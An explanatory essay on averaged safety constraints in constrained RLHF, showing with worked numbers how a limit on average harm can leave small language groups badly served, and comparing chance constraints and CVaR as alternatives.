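# Whose Inputs Does an Averaged Safety Constraint Protect?

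## How a limit on harm becomes an average

Developers who train a language model usually want it to be as useful as possible while doing little harm. One way to combine these aims is an averaged constraint, sometimes called an expected constraint. The developer sets a limit, and the model's harm, averaged over a large collection of prompts and the model's responses to them, must not exceed it. Because the limit applies to the average, it puts no separate limit on the harm that reaches any one group of people.

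Suppose a developer allows 2% harmful responses and tests a model on 10,000 prompts, 9,800 of them in English and 200 in Zulu. The model gives harmful answers to 80 of the English prompts and to 100 of the Zulu ones. That makes 180 in 10,000, or 1.8%, and the model passes. An English speaker gets a harmful answer less than once in a hundred prompts, a Zulu speaker every second time. (The numbers are invented.)

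The result depends on the mix of prompts the developer put into the test. The prompt distribution is the collection of prompts, with their relative frequencies, over which training or testing averages. A group share, written p, is the fraction of that distribution that comes from one group, here 2% for Zulu speakers. If the developer had drawn half the prompts from each language, the same model would have failed with a rate of about 25%.

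### Reward models and cost models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) involved averages before anyone added a safety limit to it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the method in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human judgements about which of two responses is better, and use them to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number for the response's quality. Finally, they draw prompts from a dataset, score the language model's responses with the reward model, and adjust the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. In this last step the language model is called the policy, because it assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. Training raises the policy's expected reward, which is an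 average over prompts and responses.

A single reward score works poorly for dangerous questions. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a fuller answer is more helpful but also more harmful. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) therefore judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Their crowdworkers labelled each question and answer as safe or unsafe against 14 categories of harm, then ranked pairs of answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings. They trained a cost model, which scores how harmful a response is, on the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels.

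The rankings train the cost model to give the more harmful of two answers a higher score. The labels train it to score unsafe answers above zero and safe answers below it, so zero is the cutoff between safe and unsafe. On test data, the cost models put between 85% and 96% of responses on the correct side of zero.

This scorer's errors affect every limit on cost. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue that the errors are systematic. They found that the Safe RLHF cost model marked some plain refusals as unsafe, apparently because the refusals contained words like "dangerous" and "unethical". They also argue that the rankings can outweigh the labels, since k answers to one prompt give k(k−1)/2 comparisons and only k labels. This second argument looks weaker, because the loss function that Dai and colleagues print includes the labels of both answers in each compared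 pair, so the number of label terms grows with the number of comparisons.

### From every response to the average response

Dai and colleagues began with a much stricter goal than an average. Write R for the reward score, C for the cost score, x for a prompt and y for a response. Their first statement of the problem reads:

maximise the average of R(y, x), subject to C(y, x) ≤ 0 for every prompt x in the distribution and every response y from the policy.

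Under this condition, the Zulu speakers in the example would have had the same protection as everyone else, however small their share of the prompts. A single unsafe response to any of their prompts in the distribution would break the rule, provided the cost model scores Zulu correctly.

The authors gave up this condition one paragraph later. Guaranteeing safety for all potential responses, they write, is "not straightforward using RL methods". They put what they call a surrogate in its place:

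maximise the average of R(y, x), subject to (the average of C(y, x)) + d ≤ 0.

Both averages are now taken over prompts and responses together. The developer chooses d, and the average cost has to stay at or below −d. In the paper's three rounds of training, this threshold was 0, then −3, then −3 again. The paper presents d as a way to control the probability of harmful responses, but the control is indirect. A lower threshold requires responses to be safer on average, but it does not fix how many have a cost above zero, which marks them as unsafe, partly because very safe responses can offset unsafe ones.

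The paper explains the change in only one sentence, but the reasoning is easy to reconstruct. A language model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any string of words, so almost any model would violate a limit that applied to every response it could produce. Pandit and colleagues, who also enforce their limit only in expectation, add that a per-response rule would make the optimisation brittle by forcing training to focus on the single worst violation.

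Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) run into a similar obstacle in *BSO*. They also start from the per-response condition and turn it into a penalty on each unsafe response. An infinite penalty would enforce the condition strictly, but even a large one makes training numerically unstable, because the updates explode or vanish. They therefore use a moderate penalty and get part of the effect of a large one by editing the training data. They swap the preference when only the more helpful answer in a pair is unsafe, and drop the pair when both are.

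There are intermediate options between limiting the cost of every response and limiting the average cost. A chance constraint limits the probability that cost exceeds a threshold, and a limit on conditional value at risk (CVaR) applies to the average cost over the worst fraction of cases. Both are the subject of *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015), which Dai and colleagues cite for the per-response objective. Chow and colleagues contrast both limits with the ordinary expectation, which they call risk-neutral, and give training algorithms for both. Safe RLHF moved from every response to the average response without using either limit, and Dai and colleagues give no reason for this.

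### The training loop

To train under the averaged constraint, Dai and colleagues use the Lagrangian method, a standard way to fold a constraint into the quantity that training optimises. It introduces a multiplier, written λ, a number that sets how heavily training penalises cost relative to helpfulness. The loop then runs like this:

1. Draw a batch of prompts from the prompt distribution and let the policy answer them. In the experiments it gave two answers to each prompt.
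2. Score each complete answer with the reward model and the cost model.
3. Adjust the policy so that answers with a high value of R − λC become more likely, with a further penalty for drifting too far from the model that training started with.
4. Compare the average cost with the threshold. If it is too high, raise λ, and if it is below the threshold, lower λ.

The last step updates λ using a moving average of recent cost scores. It multiplies the learning rate, the current λ, and the average cost minus the threshold, then adds the result to the logarithm of λ. With the later settings (learning rate 0.04, threshold −3) and λ at 1, an average cost of −1 is 2 above the threshold and raises λ to about 1.08. An average cost of −5 lowers it to about 0.92.

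The Safe RLHF paper also tested seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100 in place of a moving multiplier. The extreme weights sacrificed one goal to the other, and the moderate ones still did worse than Safe RLHF on the two together. Training with the moving multiplier plainly reduced harm overall. After three rounds, the share of responses to the paper's own test prompts that crowdworkers flagged as harmful had dropped from 53.08% to 2.45%.

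The same multiplier, λ, applies to every prompt, and it is adjusted according to the average harm across all of them. If harm is rare in English and common in Zulu, but most prompts are in English, the average drops below the threshold and λ falls for both languages.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, derive the best policy for the ideal case in which it can take any form. For each prompt, this policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by exp((R − λC)/β), then rescales the results to add up to one. β sets how strongly training holds the policy near the starting model. They call the best λ a "shadow price for harmfulness", and it is the same for every prompt.

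The same penalty can leave very different rates of harm in two languages. Suppose it cuts the odds of a harmful answer fifty-fold in both English and Zulu. If the starting model gave harmful answers to 10% of English prompts, that rate falls to about 0.2%. If it gave them to 90% of Zulu prompts, that rate falls only to about 15%. With Zulu at 2% of the distribution, the overall rate is roughly 0.5%, comfortably within the developer's limit. Real training may well be worse for the smaller group than this ideal case, since only one prompt in fifty trains the network directly on Zulu.

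### Methods that kept the expectation

Many later methods changed how the training works but kept the averaged constraint. In *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024) do without reinforcement learning. For a given λ, they rank pairs of answers by R − λC and train the model directly on those preferences, then adjust λ according to the average violation. They set the limit on average cost at zero and sampled five responses to each of 2,000 prompts. The version they judged best met the limit with an average cost of −0.58, but the spread around that average was 16.70, so a good many responses must have scored well above zero. They note that their objective concentrates on expected cost and puts less emphasis on variance.

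Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, train for reward and safety in separate stages, in either order, and prove that in theory the order does not affect the best policy. Their safety condition is again an expectation over prompts and responses. Pandit and colleagues replace the changing multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only while average cost is above the limit. Chittepu and colleagues do not change the model's weights. They set λ using a small set of calibration prompts, then choose among responses by R − λC when the model is in use. The choice of prompts therefore matters again at calibration, and they warn that the calibration may be sensitive to a mismatch between those prompts and the ones users send.

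*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still treats this formulation as the standard constrained objective for RLHF, and *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes alternating between policy and multiplier updates as usual practice. Chittepu and colleagues point to two exceptions that replace the expectation, one with a high-confidence guarantee and the other with a condition on the whole distribution of costs.

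All of this is research literature, and most of the experiments use small open models. It is hard to know how many commercial models were trained with an explicit averaged constraint because, as Lambert notes, the developers of the most complex models have not released full details of their training.

### Writer, target and bystander

The Zulu speakers in the opening example write the prompts. A person can also be the target of someone else's prompt, or be affected by an answer without appearing in the conversation.

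Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) draw part of this distinction in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, an OpenAI study. They use "first-person fairness" for fairness to the user who is chatting, and contrast it with fairness to third persons, such as job applicants whom a system ranks. In one example, Lakisha asks a chatbot to help with a reference letter for Emily, who wants a job at Harvard. Lakisha writes the prompt, Emily is its subject, and the result affects Harvard.

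The same distinction applies to the attack prompts that Dai and colleagues used to probe their models. In one, a researcher told the model to argue as a person who thinks all Muslims are dangerous, and the first-round model complied. Muslims were the target of that prompt. Another prompt asked for the ideal murder weapon. The people a good answer might harm neither wrote that prompt nor appear in it.

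A cost model can detect harm in all of these cases, since the 14 categories include discrimination and violence as well as self-harm. A group's share of the distribution is harder to define, because the share of prompts the group writes differs from the share that targets it. Muslims, for example, may write a small fraction of the prompts in a dataset and be the target of a larger or smaller fraction. A developer who set a separate limit for each language would protect people who write in Zulu, but would not specifically protect Muslims targeted by hostile prompts in English.

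Some shares are also easier to measure than others. The text of a prompt shows its language and often its target, but it usually contains no sign of the people the answer will affect later, so a developer can't compute their share.

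## How an average can hide harm to one group

A model can satisfy an averaged constraint while serving one group very badly. This can happen in at least five ways. The simplest is that the group has no prompts in the distribution. Dilution and cancellation follow from the arithmetic of averages, whatever the training method. A shared multiplier and an inaccurate cost model cause harm during training.

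### Dilution

Suppose a harmful response scores 1 and a harmless one scores 0, so the average score is the rate of harmful responses. Each group adds its share times its rate to the average. No group can add less than zero, so if the average is limited to d, a group with share p can have any rate up to d/p. It can reach d/p only if the other groups get no harmful responses.

Take four languages, A to D, and a limit of 2%:

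| Language | Share of prompts | Harmful-response rate | Added to the average | Highest rate the limit allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 1% | 0.80 points | 2.5% |
| B | 14% | 2% | 0.28 points | 14.3% |
| C | 5% | 10% | 0.50 points | 40% |
| D | 1% | 40% | 0.40 points | 100% |

The average is 1.98%, so the model passes, even though speakers of D write 1% of the prompts and receive a fifth of all the harmful responses. The limit guarantees them no protection, because d/p is 200% for D. Even if the model answered every prompt in D harmfully, those responses would contribute only one percentage point to the average. The limit also guarantees no protection to any other group whose share of the prompts is no larger than the limit.

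The average also gives a developer little reason to work on D. Ending harm in D would lower the average by 0.4 points. Cutting the rate in A from 1% to 0.5% would lower it by as much, and is probably easier, since there is likely to be far more text in A to train on. After that improvement, the rate in D could rise from 40% to 82% before the model reached the limit.

Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) prove a general version of this in *Beyond Average Safety*. They study fine-tuning that makes a safe model less safe, and they define cost as how much worse the model does on each safety example. For any level of damage τ and any fraction of cases α, if α × τ is below the limit on the average, some distribution of costs meets the limit and still exceeds τ in at least a fraction α of cases. The proof sets the cost just above τ for that fraction and at zero for the rest. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*,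 Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) object to averaged limits on similar grounds, since the expectation is only one statistic of the costs and can miss rare, severe harm.

The proof shows that such distributions are possible, but not that training produces them. The bad cases also need not belong to one group. Averaging allows harm to be concentrated in one group, but something else has to cause that concentration. If the 1.98% of harmful responses were spread evenly across the four languages, speakers of one language would be no worse off than speakers of another.

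More testing does not stop an average from hiding harm to one group. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, train a model on some of their prompts and test it on the rest. Their method returns the model only if an upper confidence bound on its average cost is within the limit, which guards against a lucky sample. With 10,000 test prompts, the four-language model would have a 95% upper bound of about 2.2% and would fail, but with two million the bound would be just under 2% and it would pass, even though D would still be at 40%.

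A low enough overall limit protects everyone. To guarantee D a rate of at most 2%, the developer would have to set that limit at 0.02%, or one harmful response in 5,000, and accept any resulting loss of helpfulness in the other languages.

### Cancellation

The ceiling of d/p holds only if costs are never negative. In Safe RLHF they often are, because safe answers get negative costs, which can offset the positive costs of unsafe ones.

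Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with two prompts in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. The answer to one has a cost of −10, and the answer to the other has a cost of +5. The average of −2.5 satisfies a limit of zero, but the second answer is still unsafe. They call this "safety compensation".

If every safe answer scored −10 and every unsafe one +5, a limit of zero on the average score would allow two-thirds of all answers to be unsafe. The stricter limit of −3 that Dai and colleagues used in their later rounds would still allow 47%. Either limit can also miss harm to a small group. If a group accounting for 5% of the answers got only unsafe ones, while everyone else got only safe ones, the average would be −9.25, far below both limits.

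A small change in everyone else's scores can offset harm to such a group in the average. If the group's answers went from −10 to +5, the overall average would rise by 0.75, but a drop in everyone else's average from −10 to −10.8 would cancel that rise. The drop would protect nobody, because answers at −10 were already safe, and it may only reflect sterner refusals. Peng and colleagues describe how some responses become too restrictive while others remain unsafe.

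Cancellation does occur with real cost scores. Peng and colleagues report a model whose average cost was already below the limit although nearly half its answers were unsafe. They chose the prompts to produce that average, so the case shows that such a gap can exist but is little evidence of how common it is. They also did not break the unsafe answers down by group.

If every negative score is counted as zero, as in their own training method, negative scores can no longer cancel positive ones. The group's average score is then again at most d/p, which protects the group only if d is small compared with its share, p.

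### One multiplier for everyone

Dilution and cancellation determine how much harm a limit permits, and the multiplier λ determines how much of that harm remains after training and where. In the ideal case from the previous section, the policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by exp((R − λC)/β), then rescales. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) had already derived a formula of this form in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*. In their work on inference-time alignment, Chittepu and colleagues show how to find the best λ. If the model would otherwise break the limit, the best λ makes the average cost equal the limit. The calculation does not depend on which group the remaining cost comes from.

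Suppose each prompt has one harmful answer, with a cost of 1, and one harmless answer, with a cost of 0. The formula then becomes a rule for the odds of harm, meaning the probability of the harmful answer divided by the probability of the harmless one:

new odds = old odds × exp((reward gain from harm − λ)/β)

The reward gain is how much higher the reward model scores the harmful answer than the harmless one. In this example, β is 1, λ is 2, and there are two groups.

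- The larger group writes 95% of the prompts. The starting model answers 10% of them harmfully, and harm brings no extra reward. The odds go from 0.111 to 0.111 × e⁻² = 0.015, which is a rate of about 1.5%.
- The smaller group writes 5% of the prompts. The starting model answers 40% of them harmfully, and the harmful answer earns 1 more in reward. The odds go from 0.667 to 0.667 × e⁻¹ = 0.245, which is a rate of about 20%.

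The average rate of harmful responses drops from 11.5% to about 2.4%. A developer with a limit of 2.4% would consider the run a success because it removed almost four-fifths of the harm. But the smaller group's share of the harmful responses has grown from 17% to 41%.

The smaller group's higher starting rate of harm and its reward gain both contribute to this. Without the reward gain, the group would end near 8%. With the gain but the larger group's starting rate, it would end near 4%. Harm therefore remains where it was most common at the start and where it earns the most reward. A reward gain could be limited to one language if, for example, the model's refusals in that language are clumsy and a reward model trained on helpfulness prefers almost any full answer.

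The developer could bring the smaller group's rate down to 2% by raising the single multiplier to about 4.5. The larger group's rate would then be near 0.1% and the average near 0.2%. To get this multiplier, the developer would have to set the limit at 0.2%, about a tenth of the original. This would also more than double the penalty on cost for every prompt from the larger group.

Huang and colleagues allow for several safety limits at once, such as harmlessness and fairness, each with its own multiplier. Separate multipliers help if one type of harm is harder to suppress than another, but each multiplier is still the same for every group.

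### A cost model that under-reads harm

The calculation so far assumes that the cost model scores harm equally well in both groups. Suppose instead that it gives a harmful answer in the smaller group a cost of 0.25 rather than 1. The penalty then falls from 2 to 0.5, which is less than the reward gain of 1, so training raises the smaller group's rate of harmful answers from 40% to about 52%.

The developer would measure an average of about 2.1%, which looks better than the 2.4% with the accurate cost model, but the true average is 4.0%. Under a limit of 2.4%, the apparent slack would let the multiplier fall to about 1.8, and the smaller group's rate would rise slightly, to 54%.

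The result is worse if the cost model scores one harmful answer in four correctly and gives the other three a cost of zero. With λ at 2, the smaller group ends near 59%, while the measured average is 1.5%. Training makes the harmful answers that the cost model detects less likely and the ones it misses more likely, so hardly any of the group's remaining harm shows up in the average.

A cost model can also score a whole language too low by a fixed amount. If every answer to a Zulu prompt scores 3 points too low, the differences between the answers stay the same. The rescaling in the ideal policy cancels the 3 points, so the Zulu answers don't change at a given λ. But the measured average cost falls, which lowers λ and weakens the penalty on harm in every language.

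Rankings alone cannot rule out such a shift because, as Huang and colleagues point out, adding any amount that depends only on the prompt leaves every comparison between two answers to that prompt unchanged. The safety labels in Safe RLHF help fix the zero point, at least in languages that the labelled data covers. Chittepu and colleagues trained the cost model for their high-confidence method only on rankings, so their guarantee concerns an average whose zero point the training data does not determine. Huang and colleagues avoid the problem by limiting the change in score relative to the starting model, which cancels the shift. But that change is still an average, so a large gain in one language can offset a loss in another.

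In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) gave reward models and language-model judges the same material in 23 languages and found that they scored it higher in languages with less training data. One reward model scored the same poor answer at −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian, although it ranked that answer below a better one in both languages. These scorers rate quality rather than harm, so a similar bias in cost models is plausible, but this result doesn't demonstrate it.

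Other scorers err in the opposite direction. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a guard model, a classifier that separates harmful from harmless text, and reports many false alarms and few misses in Indic and Southeast Asian languages, where its harmful training examples were scarcest. A cost model with this fault would penalise harmless answers, and speakers of those languages would get refusals or poor answers to harmless prompts, which is called over-refusal. Both errors can also affect the same people. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested five moderation systems in eleven languages, and one system had its worst rates of both false alarms and misses in the same language. Scarce data therefore makes a scorer less reliable in a language, but we can't tell from scarcity alone whether users there will see more harm or more refusals.

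### Absence

A group with a share of zero adds nothing to the average, whatever happens to that group. Leaving out a badly served group can even make a model look safer. If the developer in the four-language example dropped D and kept the other three languages in proportion, the average would fall from 1.98% to 1.60% with no change to the model.

The formula for the ideal policy describes the best answers only to prompts that occur in the distribution. For all other prompts, a model's behaviour depends on how its training generalises. A model that has learned to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions in English may also refuse them in Hausa, but the constraint does not require it to.

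Recent tests suggest that safety carries over only partly between languages. *AfriGuard* (2026) compares safety prompts in African languages with their English translations and finds that models that are safer in English often have larger safety gaps between the languages. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) tests whether a signal in models' internal representations that separates harmful from harmless prompts in well-resourced languages also works in others. It measures separation by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the harmless prompts closely resembled harmful ones, AUROC fell by less than 0.04 in well-resourced languages and by 0.20 to 0.42 in low-resource languages, which have little text available for training.

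A group can also be missing from the data as a target of abuse. A prompt collection might include many Hindi prompts but no requests for abuse aimed at Dalits. The averaged constraint would then cover prompts written by Hindi speakers, including Dalits, but would not limit the abuse about Dalits that other users ask the model to write.

### When training moves harm

An averaged constraint often leaves existing harm in a small group rather than shifting new harm onto it. In the two-group example with an accurate cost model, the smaller group's rate fell from 40% to 20%. Training for reward alone, with λ at zero, would have raised it to 64%. The constraint helped this group on either comparison, though it helped the larger group more.

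In the ideal case, raising the multiplier λ can never make a group worse off as measured by the cost model. Chittepu and colleagues calculate that, as λ rises, the average cost falls at a rate equal to the variance of the cost among the answers to each prompt, averaged over prompts and divided by β. The same calculation works for a single prompt. Since a variance can't be negative, raising λ lowers each prompt's expected cost or leaves it unchanged.

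Training shifts harm onto a group when harmful answers gain more in reward than they lose to the penalty. In the two-group example, the smaller group's harm rate rises above its starting level whenever the reward gain is larger than λ times the fraction of harm that the cost model detects. With a reward gain of 1 and λ at 2, the rate rises if the cost model detects less than half of the harm and falls if it detects more.

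Reducing harm in the larger group can also increase harm in the smaller one, even if the cost model is accurate. Suppose better data halves the larger group's starting rate of harmful answers from 10% to 5%, and the developer keeps the limit at 2.4%. A smaller penalty is now enough to meet the limit, so λ falls from 2 to about 1.57. The larger group ends at 1.1% instead of 1.5%, and the smaller group at 27% instead of 20%. The smaller group's prompts and the starting model's answers to them have not changed. Its members get more harmful answers because the larger group's improvement left room under the limit, which training used to increase reward.

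These results assume that the policy can adjust its answers to each prompt separately. A real network uses the same weights for all prompts, so training on one language can change behaviour in another. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that ordinary supervised fine-tuning on four languages lowered the average success rate of attacks over ten languages from 21.7% to 17.1%, but raised the rate in Javanese, which was not among the four, from 19.7% to 35.9%. On a second benchmark the Javanese rate fell slightly, so the rise may be specific to the first benchmark's prompts. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds that even harmless training data can shift a model's safety, and that non-English data typically shifts it further than English data, sometimes for the better. Neither experiment used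 an averaged constraint, but they show that training in some languages can increase harm in another.

A developer who looks only at the average cannot tell these cases apart. In the example with better data for the larger group, the average is 2.4% both before and after the change. Comparing the smaller group's rate before and after training would not reveal the loss either, because 27% is still well below the 40% it started from. The developer would have to compare the 27% with the 20% the group reached in the earlier training run.

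## What chance constraints and CVaR guarantee

An average reduces thousands of costs to one number. Chance constraints, from operations research, and limits on conditional value at risk (CVaR), from finance, keep more information about how those costs are distributed. How well either protects a small group depends on the group's share p and the parameters the developer picks.

### Counting the bad cases

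A chance constraint has two settings, a threshold τ and a fraction δ. It requires that

the fraction of cases with a cost above τ is at most δ.

*Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs* (Nemirovski and Shapiro, 2006) describes chance constraints as a compromise for when enforcing a limit in every case would be too costly or impossible. Dai and colleagues were in that situation when they gave up their per-response rule.

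If a group makes up a share p of all cases, and a fraction q of its cases exceed the threshold, then those cases make up p × q of all cases. That product can't be larger than δ, so q is at most δ/p, or 100% if p is no larger than δ. With δ at 2%, languages A to D from the previous section have the same ceilings as under a 2% limit on the average, from 2.5% for A to 100% for D.

The match holds whenever a harmful response has a cost of 1, a harmless one has a cost of 0, and each case is one prompt with one response. The fraction of cases above any threshold between 0 and 1 is then the average cost. A developer who replaced "the average cost must be at most 0.02" with "at most 2% of responses may be harmful" would therefore be imposing the same constraint.

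The two limits can give different results when costs are graded. In the earlier example, a group with 5% of the answers gets only unsafe ones, at a cost of +5, while everyone else's answers cost −10. The average of −9.25 looks excellent, but 5% of the answers are above zero, so the model fails a chance constraint with τ at 0 and δ at 2%. Making the safe answers even safer cannot change that, so a chance constraint rules out cancellation. It still allows dilution, since a group with 2% of the answers could get only unsafe ones.

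The count also doesn't depend on severity, so an answer with a cost of 50 counts the same as one with a cost of 5. The violations that the limit permits can therefore be as bad as the cost scale allows. Some analyses assume a maximum cost. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025), for example, assumes that all costs lie within a fixed range.

The limits also differ if the developer measures each prompt's harm rate by sampling many answers and recording the fraction that are harmful. A chance constraint can then require that at most a fraction δ of prompts have a harm rate above τ. Suppose δ is 2% and every prompt has its language's harm rate, which is 1% in A, 2% in B, 10% in C and 40% in D. With τ at 5%, the model fails because all prompts in C and D exceed τ, and they make up 6% of the distribution. With τ at 20%, the model passes because only the prompts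 in D exceed τ, and they make up 1%.

That pass gives speakers of D no assurance, because all the prompts in D fit within the permitted 2%. If the developer lowered δ to 0.5%, the model would fail, and to pass it would need to bring at least half of the prompts in D below the threshold. In general, a chance constraint protects a group only if δ is smaller than p, and it then covers at least a fraction 1 − δ/p of the group's cases.

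### What an average already implies

Entesari and Fazlyab motivate their chance constraint with the previous section's proposition that a limit μ on the average can leave a fraction δ of cases above a threshold τ whenever δ × τ is less than μ.

If costs are never negative, Markov's inequality shows that the fraction of cases costing τ or more can't be larger than μ/τ, because those cases contribute at least τ times their fraction to the average. On a harm scale from 0 to 10, an average of at most 0.2 therefore guarantees that no more than 4% of answers score 5 or higher, and no better guarantee follows from the average alone. To guarantee no more than 1%, the developer would have to lower the limit to 0.05.

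So an averaged limit on non-negative costs is already a chance constraint, though a loose one. It is looser still for a group, because the group's average can be as high as μ/p, and the fraction of its answers that score τ or higher can therefore reach μ/(pτ). In the example, that fraction can reach 100% for any group with a share of 4% or less.

Markov's inequality requires non-negative costs, which the proposition assumes. The averaged limit that Entesari and Fazlyab criticise allows negative costs, because fine-tuning can make some safe answers more likely and others less likely. Negative costs on some inputs can offset positive costs on others, so such a limit is weaker than the proposition suggests.

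### Probability over what?

The probability in "unsafe with probability at most 5%" can be taken over prompts, over repeated answers to one prompt, or over the data that the developer happened to collect. These three readings have different consequences for a small group.

Entesari and Fazlyab define their probability over a stored set of safety examples, each a prompt with a safe answer. For each example, they measure how much fine-tuning lowers the log-probability that the model gives to the stored answer. A drop of 0.1 makes the answer about 10% less probable. In their main experiments, they allow at most 5% of examples to have a larger drop. They acknowledge that this doesn't measure what the fine-tuned model writes itself, and suggest scoring the model's own answers as an extension.

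In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) consider the chance that a model's next answer to one fixed prompt is harmful. They object that earlier estimates mostly measured the randomness in the choice of prompt. A standard way to bound the chance for a single prompt is to draw many answers and compute a Clopper–Pearson interval, an exact confidence interval for a proportion. By its formula, if a thousand answers are all harmless, we can say with 99% confidence only that the chance of harm is below about 0.53%. Getting below 0.1% takes about 5,300 harmless answers, all to the same prompt. The result also depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks its words. In one of their examples, they found no harmful answers when sampling at a temperature of 0.7 and four at 1.0.

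Chittepu and colleagues use probability in another way in the high-confidence method from the previous section. They limit the chance that the random data their procedure receives will lead it to return a model whose true average cost is over the limit. With a 95% guarantee, at most one run in twenty would return such a model. The guarantee doesn't mean that 95% of prompts or groups are safe.

These statements can differ greatly for the same model. In the four-language model, only 1% of prompts have a harm rate above 20%, so the model passes a 5% limit on the share of such prompts. Yet the chance of a harmful answer to any single prompt in D is 40%. With a large enough test, a developer could be 95% confident that the average harm rate is below 2%.

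A developer can also combine them and demand 99% confidence that fewer than 1% of prompts exceed the threshold. One classical method enforces the limit on every case in a large random sample while choosing the solution. Nemirovski and Shapiro calculate that this takes 285,063 cases for a problem with only 200 variables. The number of cases grows in proportion to the number of variables, so the method is infeasible for a model with billions of weights. Testing a finished model on fresh prompts takes far fewer cases. By the Clopper–Pearson formula, 528 prompts without a violation are enough, whatever the size of the model. But the same assurance about D requires 528 prompts from D, and a developer would have to draw about 52,800 prompts from the whole distribution to get that many.

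### The average of the worst cases

CVaR at level α is the average cost over the worst fraction α of cases. It builds on a quantile that finance calls value at risk, which is the lowest number v such that at least a fraction 1 − α of cases have a cost of at most v. The survey *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)* (2019) explains that a chance constraint is equivalent to a limit on this quantile. The quantile v is at most τ if and only if at most a fraction α of cases have a cost above τ.

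Each prompt's cost is again its harm rate. In the four-language example, 94% of prompts have a rate of 2% or less and 99% have a rate of 10% or less. The quantile is therefore 10% for both α = 5% and α = 1%. The quantile for α = 1% would stay at 10% even if the model began to answer every prompt in D harmfully.

CVaR does respond to D. The worst 5% of prompts are all of those in D (1% of the distribution) and four-fifths of those in C (another 4%), so CVaR is their average rate, (1 × 40% + 4 × 10%)/5 = 16%. If D's rate rose to 100%, CVaR would rise to 28%. At α = 1%, the worst prompts are exactly those in D, so CVaR equals D's current rate of 40%.

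A cost threshold can't cut through C in this way, because all of its prompts have the same cost. Averaging over every prompt at or above the quantile would give 15%, and averaging over only those strictly above it would give 40%. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, note that most definitions of a tail average agree when losses are continuous but can differ when the distribution has jumps. CVaR handles a jump by counting only the share of the tied prompts needed to fill the tail, which *Risk management using conditional Value-at-Risk* describes as splitting the "atom" of probability at the quantile.

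The formula that made CVaR practical comes from Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*:

CVaR = the minimum over η of: η + (1/α) × (the average of max(C − η, 0)).

Here η is a trial cutoff, and the average covers all cases. With α at 5% and η at 10%, only prompts in D exceed the cutoff. They exceed it by 30 points and make up 1% of the distribution, so the average excess is 0.3 points. Dividing by 5% gives 6 points, and adding η gives 16%. The quantile is always a value of η that gives the minimum, so an optimiser can adjust η together with everything else without sorting the cases. Rockafellar and Uryasev assumed for simplicity that losses have no ties, and *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (2002) extended the approach to distributions like this one.

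### What CVaR promises a group

If a group's share p is at least α, its average cost can't be higher than CVaR. The formula gives a short proof.

1. For any η, each cost C is at most η + max(C − η, 0). The group's average cost is therefore at most η plus the group's average excess over η.
2. An excess is never negative, so the group's cases contribute no more excess than all cases together. The group's average excess is therefore at most the overall average excess divided by p.
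3. Since p is at least α, dividing by α instead gives a number at least as large. The group's average cost is at most η + (1/α) × (the overall average excess).
4. This is true for every η, including the one that gives the minimum, and the minimum is CVaR.

The proof doesn't depend on which group is chosen, so the bound holds for languages, regions, age groups and any other way of dividing up the prompts, whether or not the developer has thought of it. Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, prove that CVaR equals the highest average cost among all subpopulations with a share of at least α, so limiting it is a form of distributionally robust constraint. Li, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Alpha and Prejudice*, give the version for a finite dataset. For example, in a test of 10,000 prompts, no group of 100 or more can have a higher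 average cost than the 100 most costly prompts.

For a smaller group, the guarantee is weaker and holds only if costs are never negative. The group's total cost is then no more than the total for the worst fraction α, so its average is at most (α/p) × CVaR. With CVaR at 16% for the worst 5%, the rate in D could be as high as 80%. An averaged constraint is the case α = 1, where the bound is again d/p.

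The following table gives the highest average rate of harm that four limits allow in each language. Each limit uses the number 2%.

| Limit | A (80% of prompts) | B (14%) | C (5%) | D (1%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of at most 2% | 2.5% | 14.3% | 40% | 100% |
| At most 2% of prompts with a harm rate above 2% | 4.5% | 16% | 41.2% | 100% |
| CVaR over the worst 5% of at most 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 10% |
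| CVaR over the worst 1% of at most 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

The chance constraint is slightly worse than the average because it also allows a rate of up to 2% on every prompt that isn't a violation. The example model, with its 40% in D, meets only the average limit.

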